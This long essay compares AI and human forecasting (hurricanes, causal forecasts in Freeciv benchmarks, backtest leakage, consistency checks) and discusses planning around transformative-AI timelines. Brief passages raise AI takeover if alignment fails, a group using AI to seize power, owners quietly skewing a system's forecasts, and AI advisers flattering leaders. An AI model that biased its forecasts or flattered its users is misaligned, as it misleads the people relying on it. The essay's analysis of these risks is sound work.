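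The Center's own verification report shows that its official track forecast was less accurate than one of the models its forecasters could consult. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. The result contradicts the Center's Wallace Hogsett, who had said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026) that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. The forecasters had a good excuse in 2025, because nobody could be sure that a new model would turn out to be the best. That excuse is weaker after a second season. The Center has since added DeepMind's model to some of its blends, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

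People still did well on rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day. Between 2023 and 2025, the official forecasts correctly predicted more of these cases than the models did. DeepMind's hurricane model arrived only in 2025, so most of that record can't be used to judge whether people can beat it.

Human forecasters also give up some accuracy to keep the forecast steady. A model may move a storm's track back and forth every six hours, while the Center shifts its track gradually until it is sure the change is real. A steady forecast can be worth the lost accuracy, because a county that orders an evacuation, cancels it and orders it again pays twice, and fewer people may leave the second time. Before Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track had the smaller average error but jumped around much more. James Franklin, a former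 branch chief at the Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

In the Atlantic between 2023 and 2025, the official storm track forecasts were about as accurate as one of the standard blends of models and changed less from one forecast to the next, so averaging several models doesn't fully explain their steadiness. But software could smooth its own forecasts too, and if it were built to balance accuracy against steadiness, it might do so better than people.

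Human forecasters may make a more lasting contribution by gathering better information. Official track forecasts are more accurate when American coastal warnings are in effect, and Cangialosi and colleagues think this is because those storms are measured more, including by aircraft that fly into them. Someone has to decide that a storm is worth a flight, and the data then improve both the machine and human forecasts.

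### Other reasons to forecast

A forecast can be accurate and still be useless if it answers the wrong question. The warehouse owner could have a perfect rainfall forecast and still not know whether her building will flood. Hatch says that on messy subjects such as geopolitics, finding the right question is "often half the battle". He points to prediction markets that paid out on a technicality unrelated to what traders thought they were betting on. Choosing a question also takes some forecasting, because nobody can ask about everything and someone has to guess which possibilities matter. That guess doesn't have to be very accurate, and people may not be the ones making it for long, since Good Judgment is building AI tools to generate questions.

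Decision makers also need to know why something is likely and what would make it less so. Telling the Future points out that a single probability doesn't include this information. Human forecasters can explain their reasoning, but they are usually too slow and expensive to work through dozens of alternatives. A machine can keep answering follow-up questions, so the need for explanations is no longer much of an argument for human forecasts.

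Accountability is a good reason to record a human forecast even when a machine's is more accurate, because the human forecast shows what the decision-maker believed. Suppose a minister approves a railway and gives it an 80% chance of opening on time, while a machine gives it 40%. If both forecasts are on record, auditors can later see that she knew of the lower one and went ahead anyway, and they can ask her why. If only the machine's forecast is on record, she can claim that she always had doubts, or that she simply followed the computer's advice.

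People also learn by forecasting. Someone who writes down a probability and later sees the outcome can find out whether she is overconfident, which she can't learn by only reading the machine's answers. This takes a lot of practice. Good Judgment requires at least 100 questions on its public site before it will consider certifying someone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that their results don't show how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills, so people may get worse at forecasting as they rely more on machines. If they do, they will also be less able to notice when a machine is wrong. To practise without acting on the weaker forecast, a trainee can write down her own number, then look at the machine's and use that for the decision.

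Forecasts also help people find out what they disagree about. Suppose two councillors are arguing over whether to build a flood wall. If one thinks the chance of a serious flood in the next ten years is 5% and the other thinks it is 40%, they disagree about the risk, and a machine's forecast of 22% may bring them closer together. If both already accept 22% and still disagree about the wall, their dispute is about how bad a flood would be and who should pay to prevent it. They will discover which kind of disagreement they have only if each is willing to state a number.

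## How to judge forecasts that people cannot match

People who can't forecast better than a machine still have to decide whether to act on its forecasts, and for many questions they can decide without understanding how it reached them. If a system gave a 20% chance on each of 500 past questions and about 100 of those events happened, they can treat its next 20% forecast as accurate to within three or four percentage points.

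A system's past record is a good guide to a new question only if the system answered before anyone knew the outcomes, the record includes its failures, and the new question resembles the old ones. A good record can also rest on one lucky guess. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a system that forecasts American politics in 2025 from before the 2024 presidential election. Many of the answers depend on who wins. A system that treats one candidate's victory as certain has roughly an even chance of an outstanding score, and may then outrank a better forecaster that allowed for both results. A good record across several periods, each with different big events, is harder to get by luck.

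AI systems are building such a record on elections, interest rates and other events that resolve within months. They have little or no record on conditional or causal forecasts, forecasts over decades, or events without precedent.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

Prediction markets offer few conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win the next election, partly because they have to refund every bet if the condition isn't met. AI companies already sell such forecasts, although AI systems did poorly in an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute. Experts at the Institute told Astral Codex Ten that they expect the systems to improve gradually, rather than leap ahead once they learn how to make these forecasts. They thought AI was still worse at them than top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person.

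People making decisions usually need a causal forecast, which predicts the difference their action would make. A conditional forecast can be perfectly accurate and still mislead them about that difference. For example, voters blame the government for hard times, so the opposition is more likely to win if the economy is already in trouble by the next election. An accurate conditional forecast could therefore show a weaker economy after an opposition win, even if the opposition's policies would strengthen it.

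| | Economy already bad | Economy good |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this before the election | 40% | 60% |
| Chance that the opposition wins | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of a recession next year if it wins | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of a recession next year if it loses | 65% | 15% |

In both columns, an opposition victory lowers the chance of a recession by five points. But the correct conditional forecasts are a 42% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 23% if it loses, because the economy is already bad in 64% of the cases where the opposition wins and in only 16% of those where it loses. A voter who took the difference between these forecasts as the effect of her vote would think the opposition nearly doubles the risk. To find the effect, she has to apply the same 40% chance of a bad economy to both results, which gives a 30% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 35% if it loses.

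So a forecaster can build a causal forecast out of conditional ones, as the Institute's experts pointed out to Astral Codex Ten. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many to ask people about, but an AI system could forecast them all. The method fails if the list leaves out an important common cause, and readers couldn't tell from the finished forecast that it was missing. Adding factors can also cause errors. For example, including business confidence in the month after the election would hide any effect that the result had through confidence.

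The mistake also occurs in practice. For FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, a member of the company asked Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, about a US law, imposed before the end of 2026, pausing the training of the most advanced AI. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster costing more than $1 billion if the pause became law, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance, and reasoned that Congress would pass it only after some great shock, probably a disaster of that kind. The higher figure did not reflect a belief that pausing would cause disasters.

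FutureSearch now sells what it calls decision forecasts, which are meant to avoid this error. They require a specific person who must decide soon, can't easily reverse the decision, and supplies the background. FutureSearch tells the system to imagine advising that person and to forecast the outcome separately for each option. These conditions suit a charity deciding whether to make a grant much better than they suit a legislature, and the company says it did not fix the example of the pause. The company also says the method appears to work as well as a great human adviser, but it bases this on reading the system's reasoning. It reports no scores for the method, and the track record it cites is for its ordinary forecasts.

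### Replaying a game with one change

Nobody can rerun an election with a different winner to check a causal forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilizations build cities, trade and fight. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, and play on from that point.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a written report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. In two pilot tests, they switched one civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, and told the models about the change. Forecasts from all nine models moved closer to what happened in the altered game, though only by 0.013 to 0.062 on average. The forecasts could still be poor. In one test, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on the original game but 0.360 after the change of government,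 much worse than the 0.25 baseline.

A larger study, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found a more basic weakness. It ran 475 Freeciv worlds to compare real changes with placebos, which were edits that should make almost no difference, and scored how well eleven models predicted the size of each effect. If a change adds 100 gold and a model predicts 250, the model's error is 150. Predicting no effect would give an error of 100, so the model scores 1 − 150/100, or −0.5. Predicting no effect always scores 0, but in the main setting all eleven models scored below that, and nine below −0.3. The models usually did better than chance at predicting whether a quantity would rise or fall, but they tended to overreact, and they changed their forecasts about as much for placebos as for real edits.

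The two results are compatible, because a model can improve a yes-or-no forecast by getting the direction right even if it badly misjudges the size of the effect. Knowing how the game works helped a great deal. The estimated maximum score was +0.39, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 unaided and +0.13 with tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities, but nobody has such a manual for a national economy.

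Skill at ordinary forecasting was also a poor guide to skill at other tasks. GLM-5.3 was the best at predicting quantities in unaltered games, but scored only half as well as Claude Opus 5 at predicting the direction of effects. Advice from Opus and Sol on how to play seemed to help another AI more than advice from Kimi K3, even though Kimi K3 was better than either at ordinary forecasting. That comparison covered only 36 worlds, so the ranking of advisers is uncertain.

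These tests used general-purpose models rather than specialised forecasting systems. The game's civilizations also follow fixed rules, while real opponents adapt. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the drop in accuracy from ordinary to causal forecasts may still be similar in the game and the real world. This is reasonable, but a buyer of causal forecasts needs evidence from her own field.

### Forecasts over decades

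A forecast for 2050 can't count toward anyone's track record until then. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues have studied forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Astral Codex Ten calls this research the "lone bright spot" in this area, but the forecasters were people. Even people who forecast well over short periods may not do so over long ones. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argued that superforecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

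When people and AI disagree about a forecast, the disagreement doesn't show who is right. For *Toward-Forager Predictions*, published on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson asked three language models how likely each of 15 cultural trends, such as less marriage and more regulation of business, was over the next century. He also asked people to rank the same trends by likelihood. The models' answers and the people's rankings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.06). Hanson noted that it will take a century to find out who was right.

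Backtesting is a shortcut in which a system forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. Start-ups do this by giving their systems snapshots of old data and trying different instructions on the same questions, the Hindustan Times reports. But keeping later information out is very hard.

The choice of questions in a backtest can give away the answers. Paleka and colleagues compare this to a visitor from 2035 asking us whether we will find alien life before 2040. The visitor can already know the answer only if we have found it by 2035, so we should say yes. A backtest run in 2025 might likewise include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if she had died, and a system that knows the date of the test can work out that the answer is no. In one published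 set of questions, at least 10% had such giveaways. If a system's Brier score on the other 90% is 0.20 and it gets the giveaways exactly right, its average improves to 0.18. That gain is nearly as large as the gap between superforecasters and the general public on ForecastBench.

Search engines also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and got pages about American politics, although the date became famous only with the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before the pandemic gave prominence to the city's virology institute. The pages were often old, but their ranking reflected what became important later.

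A model tested on past events may have learned the outcomes in training. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that instructing a model to ignore everything after a certain date doesn't work, because models can't reliably separate later information from earlier information. Testing only on events after the model's training ended is safer, but developers publish only approximate dates for the end of training, and the test can cover only a few recent months.

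Training a model only on old text would give a cleaner test. A model that had read nothing written after 1990 could forecast 2015, and researchers could score the forecast immediately. Astral Codex Ten describes removing all knowledge of modern events as the dream experiment. But there is much less old text to learn from, so the model would probably be weaker than current ones, and researchers would choose the questions knowing which developments turned out to matter. A good result would suggest that long-range forecasting is possible for AI, but it would not show that a different model's forecasts of 2050 are reliable.

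Forecasts of the strategy game Freeciv give some idea of how accuracy falls as events get further away. Lee and colleagues found that the average Brier score across nine models was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for events 210 turns ahead, where a higher score is worse. A well-calibrated forecaster with no useful information would score no worse than 0.25 on average, so the forecasts at 210 turns were overconfident as well as uninformative.

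**Events without precedent.** Overconfidence is most dangerous when a long trend may suddenly break. In the longest-range Freeciv forecasts, the model gave each civilization's treasury only a 10% chance of ending below a certain level, but about half did. More capable models may do worse here. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that they made poorer forecasts of quantities that grow at an increasing rate but may abruptly change course, as epidemics and financial bubbles do. A high score on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show that a model can forecast such changes well.

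### Checking whether forecasts fit together

People who can't tell whether a forecast is right can sometimes tell that it contradicts another forecast. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a system that puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the system must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team can't win the World Cup without doing so.

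Other errors are harder to spot. Suppose a shipping firm asks about strikes next year, and the system gives a port strike 40%, a rail strike 30%, both strikes 20%, and at least one of them 60%. Each number looks reasonable, but the four don't fit together. For any two events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B)

where "A or B" includes the case where both happen. Here the left side is 70% and the right side is 80%.

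If the system had to trade at its own probabilities, anyone could take its money without knowing anything about strikes. Suppose each contract pays a dollar if the event it covers happens. A trader buys a contract on the port strike from the system for 40 cents and one on the rail strike for 30 cents. She sells the system a contract on at least one strike for 60 cents and one on both for 20 cents. She takes in 80 cents and spends 70, so she starts 10 cents ahead.

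| What happens | Trader receives | Trader pays | Her final profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | $0 | $0 | 10 cents |
| One strike | $1 | $1 | 10 cents |
| Both strikes | $2 | $2 | 10 cents |

The system loses 10 cents whatever happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses guaranteed profits of this kind to measure inconsistency across ten checks. One check is that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, must equal the chance of both. In the example, if the chance of a port strike is 40% and the chance of both a port strike and a rail strike is 20%, the chance of a rail strike if the ports strike must be 50%.

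These checks are especially useful because they can be run before the outcome is known. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 of them for forecasts about 2028. Among the models they tested in 2024, more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, but there was little correlation for others. The questions had all resolved within a few months, so it is a guess that the same holds for forecasts that look decades ahead.

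A failed consistency check proves that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one. It also doesn't prove that a person would do better. Fluri and colleagues found that the chess program Leela Chess Zero sometimes gave very different winning chances for the same position after they rotated or mirrored the board, even though it is far stronger than any human player.

Passing the consistency checks proves even less, because a forecaster who gives rain 90% and no rain 10% is consistent, and so is one who gives the reverse. When Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted its answers to fit together, it did better on the checks it was adjusting for, but its forecasts got no more accurate. The checks also can't catch forecasts that confuse correlation with cause. Claude Opus 5's forecasts about the AI pause would mislead a legislator about the effects of a pause, yet they are consistent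 if its overall forecast for a disaster is about 9%, because 1.5% of 62% plus 98.5% of 8% comes to 8.8%.

### When to set a forecast aside

Scott Alexander faced this problem when two AI systems put the chance of a US-China treaty to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%. He set these forecasts aside on Astral Codex Ten, arguing that the systems are probably not good at such questions and that AI experts, including members of his own movement, had outperformed superforecasters on the future of AI. But he admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his view of the world.

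The first reason is partly right. There has never been a treaty like this, and no system has a record on such questions. That justifies trusting the number less, but it doesn't show that the number is too low. The true chance could just as well be 0.1%. The second reason is weaker, because the experts' better record is mostly on how fast AI would improve. A treaty depends on what two governments want, and a good sense of AI progress may not help much in predicting that.

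Halving the rate of colds by 2040 would also be unprecedented, yet Alexander was encouraged when the same two systems and a human superforecaster gave similar forecasts for it. He raised the objection only for the treaty, where he disliked the answer, although the treaty question may be stranger.

To reject the systems' forecast with reasons, he would say what they had got wrong and give his own number. For example, he might think there is a 20% chance of an AI accident that frightens both governments, a 15% chance of a treaty if that happens, and a 0.5% chance of one if it doesn't, which gives a forecast of 3.4%. Other people could argue with each part, and he could ask the systems for the same three numbers to find out where they disagreed with him. The disagreement might be only about the wording, since the question required cryptographic checks on data centres, and a treaty enforced by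 human inspectors would not count.

A refusal to accept a forecast is more likely to be motivated reasoning if the person offers no alternative forecast, or would have welcomed a forecast of 30% from the same systems. One safeguard is to write down, before seeing a system's answers, which questions it can be trusted on.

Alexander's movement could also accept the 1% and carry on. People reasonably pay for fire insurance against less likely events, and a small chance of preventing a catastrophe can be worth a lot of money. The movement needs to know how much its campaign would raise the chance of a treaty. That is a causal question, and the low forecasts may already include the campaign's effect. But no track record could confirm an answer such as "from 1% to 1.2%", because telling those two chances apart reliably would take about 10,000 similar cases.

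### Shared errors and owners' interests

Agreement between two AI systems makes their forecast more convincing only if they don't always make the same mistakes. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a treaty is a serious prospect. She believes that an AI system would dismiss a serious prospect 30% of the time and a hopeless one every time. After one system dismisses the treaty, she should lower her estimate to about 3%. If a second system also dismisses it, she should go down to about 1% if the systems' errors are independent, but stay at 3% if they always make the same errors.

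Li and colleagues found the same overreaction in language models from several developers, so systems built on different models may share weaknesses. A human expert who disagrees may therefore deserve more attention than a third system that agrees.

Reading the reasons behind a forecast helps, as the example of the AI pause shows. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts and explanations from three AI systems, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, beside forecasts from experts and the Metaculus community. Readers can look for an assumption that all three systems make. But a plausible explanation is not evidence that a forecast is accurate. Tim Harford points out in a Financial Times column, republished in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*, that experts and language models are both good at producing reasons that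 sound logical.

Harford is also uneasy about large companies controlling systems that make very accurate forecasts, because people often use predictions to shape the future. Some customers also have a stake in the forecasts. The Straits Times reports that Mantic supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation of its industry, and has worked for the British government. Neither source gives evidence that anyone has deliberately skewed a forecast, but a track record would offer little protection if someone did.

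Suppose a firm's system answers 1,000 questions, and the firm shifts ten of the answers by ten percentage points to suit its own interests. If the original forecasts were well calibrated, the change would worsen the average Brier score by only about 0.0001, which is too little to notice. If the ten questions were about 2050, the change would not affect the score for decades.

A user can make such interference harder by hiding which answer she wants and by asking a rival system whose owner has different interests. Consistency checks may also help. An owner who lowers the forecast for a new regulation, but forgets the forecast for that regulation and a tax rise together, may leave the pair rated more likely than the regulation alone, which is impossible. But an owner who changes the assumptions behind all the forecasts can bias them and still keep them consistent.

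## What to plan now and what to leave to better forecasters

A planner who can't yet trust AI forecasts of the distant future might decide to wait until she can. If Schwarz of FutureSearch is right that today's decision-making will look primitive by 2030, a government might as well wait until then to plan for transformative AI.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject, as a general rule, a more sweeping version of this argument, which holds that the only problem worth working on now is alignment, or getting machines to pursue the goals people intend. Many people who expect superintelligence hold this view because they think that if alignment fails, the machines will take over and no other preparation will matter, and if it succeeds, the machines can solve the remaining problems for us. MacAskill and Moorhouse do agree that some work should wait.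 For example, if AI is about to transform the search for new drugs, looking for candidates by hand today helps only the patients who fall ill before that happens.

The argument for waiting has three hidden premises:

1. The better forecaster will arrive before the decision is due.
2. People will be able to trust it on that decision.
3. Waiting costs little.

The second premise is doubtful for plans about AI itself. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Scott Alexander asked experts at the Forecasting Research Institute whether he could correct for this by telling an AI system to assume fast progress. They said the system then gives higher numbers on every question about AI, without really working out what fast progress would imply. In the Freeciv tests, skill at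 ordinary forecasts was also a poor guide to skill at the causal forecasts that planners need. This casts doubt on MacAskill and Moorhouse's hope that people will trust a machine on more controversial questions once it has a strong record on checkable ones.

### What a year's delay costs

Even a forecaster that everyone can trust may not be worth waiting for. Suppose a port can spend 10 on protecting its control systems against a cyberattack that would cost it 100. The chance of an attack is 20%, so doing nothing has an expected cost of 20, and the port should pay for protection under the cost-loss rule. It could instead wait a year for a perfect forecast and pay only if an attack is coming, but it could be attacked during that year.

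If f is the share of the risk that falls in the first year, the expected cost of waiting is

100 × 0.2 × f + 10 × 0.2 × (1 − f) = 2 + 18f

The first term is the expected loss from an attack during the wait. The second is the cost of protection, which the port now buys only when it needs it.

| Share of the risk in the first year | Expected loss during the wait | Expected cost of protection afterwards | Total cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
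|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 10 |
| 30% | 6.0 | 1.4 | 7.4 | 10 |
| about 44% | 8.9 | 1.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | 12.0 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 10 |

So the port should wait if less than about 44% of the risk falls in the first year, and act now if more does. If AI also halves the price of protection during the year, the break-even point rises only to 47%, because a port with a perfect forecast rarely has to buy any.

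An imperfect forecast lowers the break-even point much more. If the forecaster catches 90% of coming attacks and raises a false alarm in 10% of the cases where none is coming, the break-even point falls to 33%. If those rates are 80% and 20%, it falls to 19%. The forecaster may also arrive late. Suppose 30% of the risk falls in the first year, and the port will have to buy protection without a forecast if the forecaster hasn't arrived by the end of that year. Waiting then makes sense only if the port is at least 68% confident that the forecaster will arrive on time.

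If protection takes a year to install, the port bears the first year's risk whatever it does. Waiting a year also exposes it to the second year's risk, which it would have avoided by starting at once. Suppose 10% of the risk falls in the first year and 60% in the second. Waiting a year would cost only 3.8 if protection worked immediately. When protection takes a year to install, acting now costs 12 and waiting costs 14.6, even with a perfect forecast. Slow measures against a danger that is about to grow should therefore start while the danger still looks small.

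All these results depend on how the risk is spread over time, which someone has to estimate today. Telling the Future points out that decisions always involve an implicit forecast. The decision to leave forecasting until later therefore involves one too.

### Which decisions can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI that can replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into ten years. People would have to make decisions much faster, but they would think no faster and their institutions might barely speed up. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if he and his colleagues had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". A president in that position would benefit from better forecasts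 but would still need time to read them, question them and persuade allies.

Some decisions have to be made before any superintelligent adviser exists. A small group might use moderately capable AI to take control of a country or an AI company. If it succeeded, nobody could later ask a superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control the superintelligence. AI might also flood public debate with persuasive falsehoods before it is good enough to help govern such uses. The port's calculation supports acting early in both cases, because much of the risk comes before the better forecaster is available.

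In other cases the chance to prevent a danger comes well before the danger itself. Countries are now setting the rules for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. New institutions take years to negotiate, and a politician elected before the transition may still be in office during it.

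Some agreements to share power are possible only while nobody knows who will reach superintelligence first. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, so both could gain by promising to share. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to make that promise, and it may have no reason to keep one it already made. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible would be very hard.

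Decisions about the advice itself are the least suitable to postpone. These include which officials may use the best systems, what data those systems learn from, and whether an AI adviser should challenge a leader or flatter him. British and American civil servants who work on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful public models when MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, and changing procurement rules takes time. If only a few company executives have a superintelligent adviser, its forecasts can't help anyone else prepare. A country also can't settle who should have access by asking a system that belongs to one of the parties competing for it.

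The rest can mostly wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse include nanotechnology and technology for shaping human preferences here because both will probably arrive late, but they would like a few people to develop expertise in them now.

Their sorting is sensible, but it depends on knowing today which early steps will help. They concede that nobody in 1925 could have foreseen many of the next century's main developments. The fact that a treaty can last 60 years is a reason to help draft it, but also a reason to worry about writing rules for technologies that nobody understands yet. Early action is safest when it keeps options open. For example, their suggested temporary ban on sending probes beyond the Solar System could be lifted later on better advice, whereas a permanent division of space among today's powers might be impossible to reverse.

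Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the idea of a sudden transition. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to learn from mistakes. That undermines the case for rushing. But they also doubt that AI will forecast geopolitical events much better than trained people, so their view doesn't support waiting for AI to advise us either.

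The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, raises the opposite objection. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that companies are not on track to align an AI that could take over their research, and that the urgent task is to pause or slow its development. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to slow the period of fastest change, but one way they suggest is to start it earlier, so that progress is spread over more years. Every other preparation would then have to be ready sooner, which is bad for measures that take years.

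### How far apart the dates are

How much anyone should do now depends on when transformative AI arrives, and informed forecasts of that date differ by decades. Lifland and colleagues published their latest forecast on 10 November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute had surveyed its panel that spring.

| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute's experts |
|---|---|---|
| What has to exist | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI on sale that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the human cost |
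| Who has to recognise it | Nobody in particular | More than half of the panel |
| Condition | No substantial deliberate slowdown | The dates assume that it happens before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80% |
| Forecast | 35 to 65% before 2028 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |

The definitions don't explain the gap. The AI Futures Project sets a higher standard of skill, which should make its date later. The panel requires a system that is on sale, affordable and widely recognised, which could delay its date, but hardly by twenty years.

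Each forecast also needs adjusting before a planner can use it. The panel's dates leave out the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the panel's probabilities by 80%, the chance that it does arrive, gives roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These figures are approximate because the medians for different questions may come from different people. The AI Futures figures leave out the chance that governments or companies slow AI development. A planner who accepts 50% before 2028, but thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, would lower the figure to 35%.

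The panel's question is also indirect, since it asks what other panelists will agree on. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticised how the Institute had reported answers to such questions. One reader replied that researchers often ask about other people's opinions because it encourages honest answers.

Much of the gap comes from newer evidence and how far to trust it. On 5 November, METR published an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, the index covers tasks that are easy to check,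 and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and had little confidence in the conclusion.

Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. After the report, they all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably exist by the end of 2027. The term roughly means an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Their simpler calculations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. They published quickly and warned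 that the modelling might contain errors.

The group's dates have moved a good deal within a year. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that the group pushed back its forecasts at the end of 2025, when its model put superintelligence in 2034. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" (an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers) had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the group said its forecasts had hardly changed and that it felt somewhat more confident in them. A government that rebuilt its plans around each new date would have made them less urgent, then more urgent again a few months later.

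Good forecasters change their forecasts when evidence arrives, but the panel has had no chance to respond to METR's report. The panel's predicted dates are probably too late, given how often such groups have underestimated AI progress. Todd found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done fairly well. But that record covers benchmarks and revenue over a year or two, so it is weaker evidence about when AI will do every office job better than people, which also depends on abilities that no benchmark measures.

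### Plans that still work if the date is wrong

Planners don't have to settle this disagreement before they act. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making for problems where experts can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions in which it fails, instead of following the usual approach of choosing the best plan for a given forecast. They use a computer model to test the plan against hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. They pick out the combinations that do the most damage, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. They leave probabilities until the end, when they ask whether the remaining failures are likely enough to worry about.

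A small example with invented figures shows the principle. Suppose a government is preparing its public services for AI that can do all office work. It can do nothing yet, start a crash programme, or start in stages by training some staff and drafting the rules now. Each figure is the total cost of the plan and of whatever goes wrong under it.

| Plan | AI arrives before 2028 | AI arrives in the 2040s | AI doesn't arrive this century | Largest regret |
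|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing yet | 100 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| Crash programme | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Start in stages | 45 | 25 | 10 | 15 |

A plan's regret is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for the same future. If AI arrives before 2028, doing nothing costs 100 and the best plan, the crash programme, costs 30, so doing nothing has a regret of 70. Starting in stages is not the best plan in any of the futures, but its regret is at most 15.

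The table also shows that the government can plan with only a rough forecast of dates. Starting in stages has a lower expected cost than either alternative whenever the chance of arrival before 2028 is between about 15% and 62%, no matter how the remaining probability is split between the other two futures. Forecasters who disagree about whether that chance is 20% or 60% can therefore agree on the plan. Someone who fully accepts the panel's dates would put the chance far below 15% and do nothing yet. But a planner who sees a one-in-three chance that the AI Futures Project is right, and takes its forecast to be 50%, would put it at about 17%, which is enough to favor starting in stages.

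This method reduces the need for forecasts but doesn't remove it. Someone has to decide which futures to include, and one extreme case can change the answer. If the government added a future in which training staff early led to disaster, starting in stages might have the largest regret. So the analysts need at least a rough idea of what is plausible. Bostrom pointed out that if the future were completely unpredictable, there would be no reason to choose one plan over another.

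Narayanan and Kapoor make a related case for resilience, which means preparing to limit damage from harms nobody has specifically predicted. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better protected against a cyberattack, with or without AI, and against a power cut. They also favour reporting systems for AI accidents and protection for whistleblowers, which help people find out sooner what is going wrong. They prefer such measures to restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, because if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, that restriction could do harm by concentrating power and allowing one failure to affect everyone.

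Resilience is an excellent first choice because much of it would be worth paying for anyway. It works best against harms that a society can survive and learn from. It offers much less protection against a permanent seizure of power, after which there may be nobody able to apply the lesson. MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that institutions could learn by trial and error quickly enough if technology moved ten times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that pace, so the two pairs disagree about resilience partly because their forecasts differ.

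### Commitments that wait for an event

A planner can also decide now what to do later, and tie the action to an event instead of a date. A coastal town might agree to raise its sea wall as soon as the average high tide passes a certain mark. The town then doesn't have to predict the year, and its councillors can't put off the argument until a flood is imminent. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest agreeing in advance on a "trigger point" for AI, such as AI having automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. They worry that a series of modest advances might never seem alarming enough to act on.

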